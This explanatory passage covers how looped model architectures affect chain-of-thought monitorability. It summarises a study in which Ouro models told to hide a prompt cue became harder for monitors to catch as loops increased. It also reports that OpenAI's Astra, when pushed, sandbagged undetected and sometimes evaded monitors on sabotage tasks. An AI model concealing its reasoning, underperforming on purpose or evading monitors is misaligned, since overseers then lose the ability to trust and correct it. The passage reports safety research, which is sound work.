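A model's design may also affect how much of its reasoning it writes down. Most language models pass each token through their layers once, but a looped model passes it through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI used this design in GPT-6 Astra, and several safety experts feared that other companies would take it so far that nobody could read their models' reasoning.

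Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* with two small models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, whose number of loops can be changed. The prompt contained a cue, which was the correct answer presented as the user's guess on five of the eight tasks and a condition that the model should take into account on the other three. As in the example of the loyal customer, they estimated R, the share of correct answers that the cue influenced. The score is the share of traces in which the monitor found this influence, divided by R and capped at 1.

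In one stress test, the prompt told the model not to reveal the cue. The scores of Ouro-1.4B then fell on three tasks as the number of loops rose from the usual four to eight:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores stayed roughly stable. Neither shorter traces nor lower accuracy explained the declines. But each estimate uses only four runs per question and version, so the estimated success rate on a single question can only be a multiple of 25%.

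A comparison across models showed no sign that looping is harmful in general. Without the stress test, the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81.35%, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth scored between 67.18% and 76.92%. The models also differ in training data and methods, which could hide an effect of looping. Nobody has run this comparison on models close to Astra's capability.

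OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection in tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks too.

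OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other evaluations, it found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. It also found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. But Astra also scored lower than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, according to the system card as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI still monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, but it says the results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.
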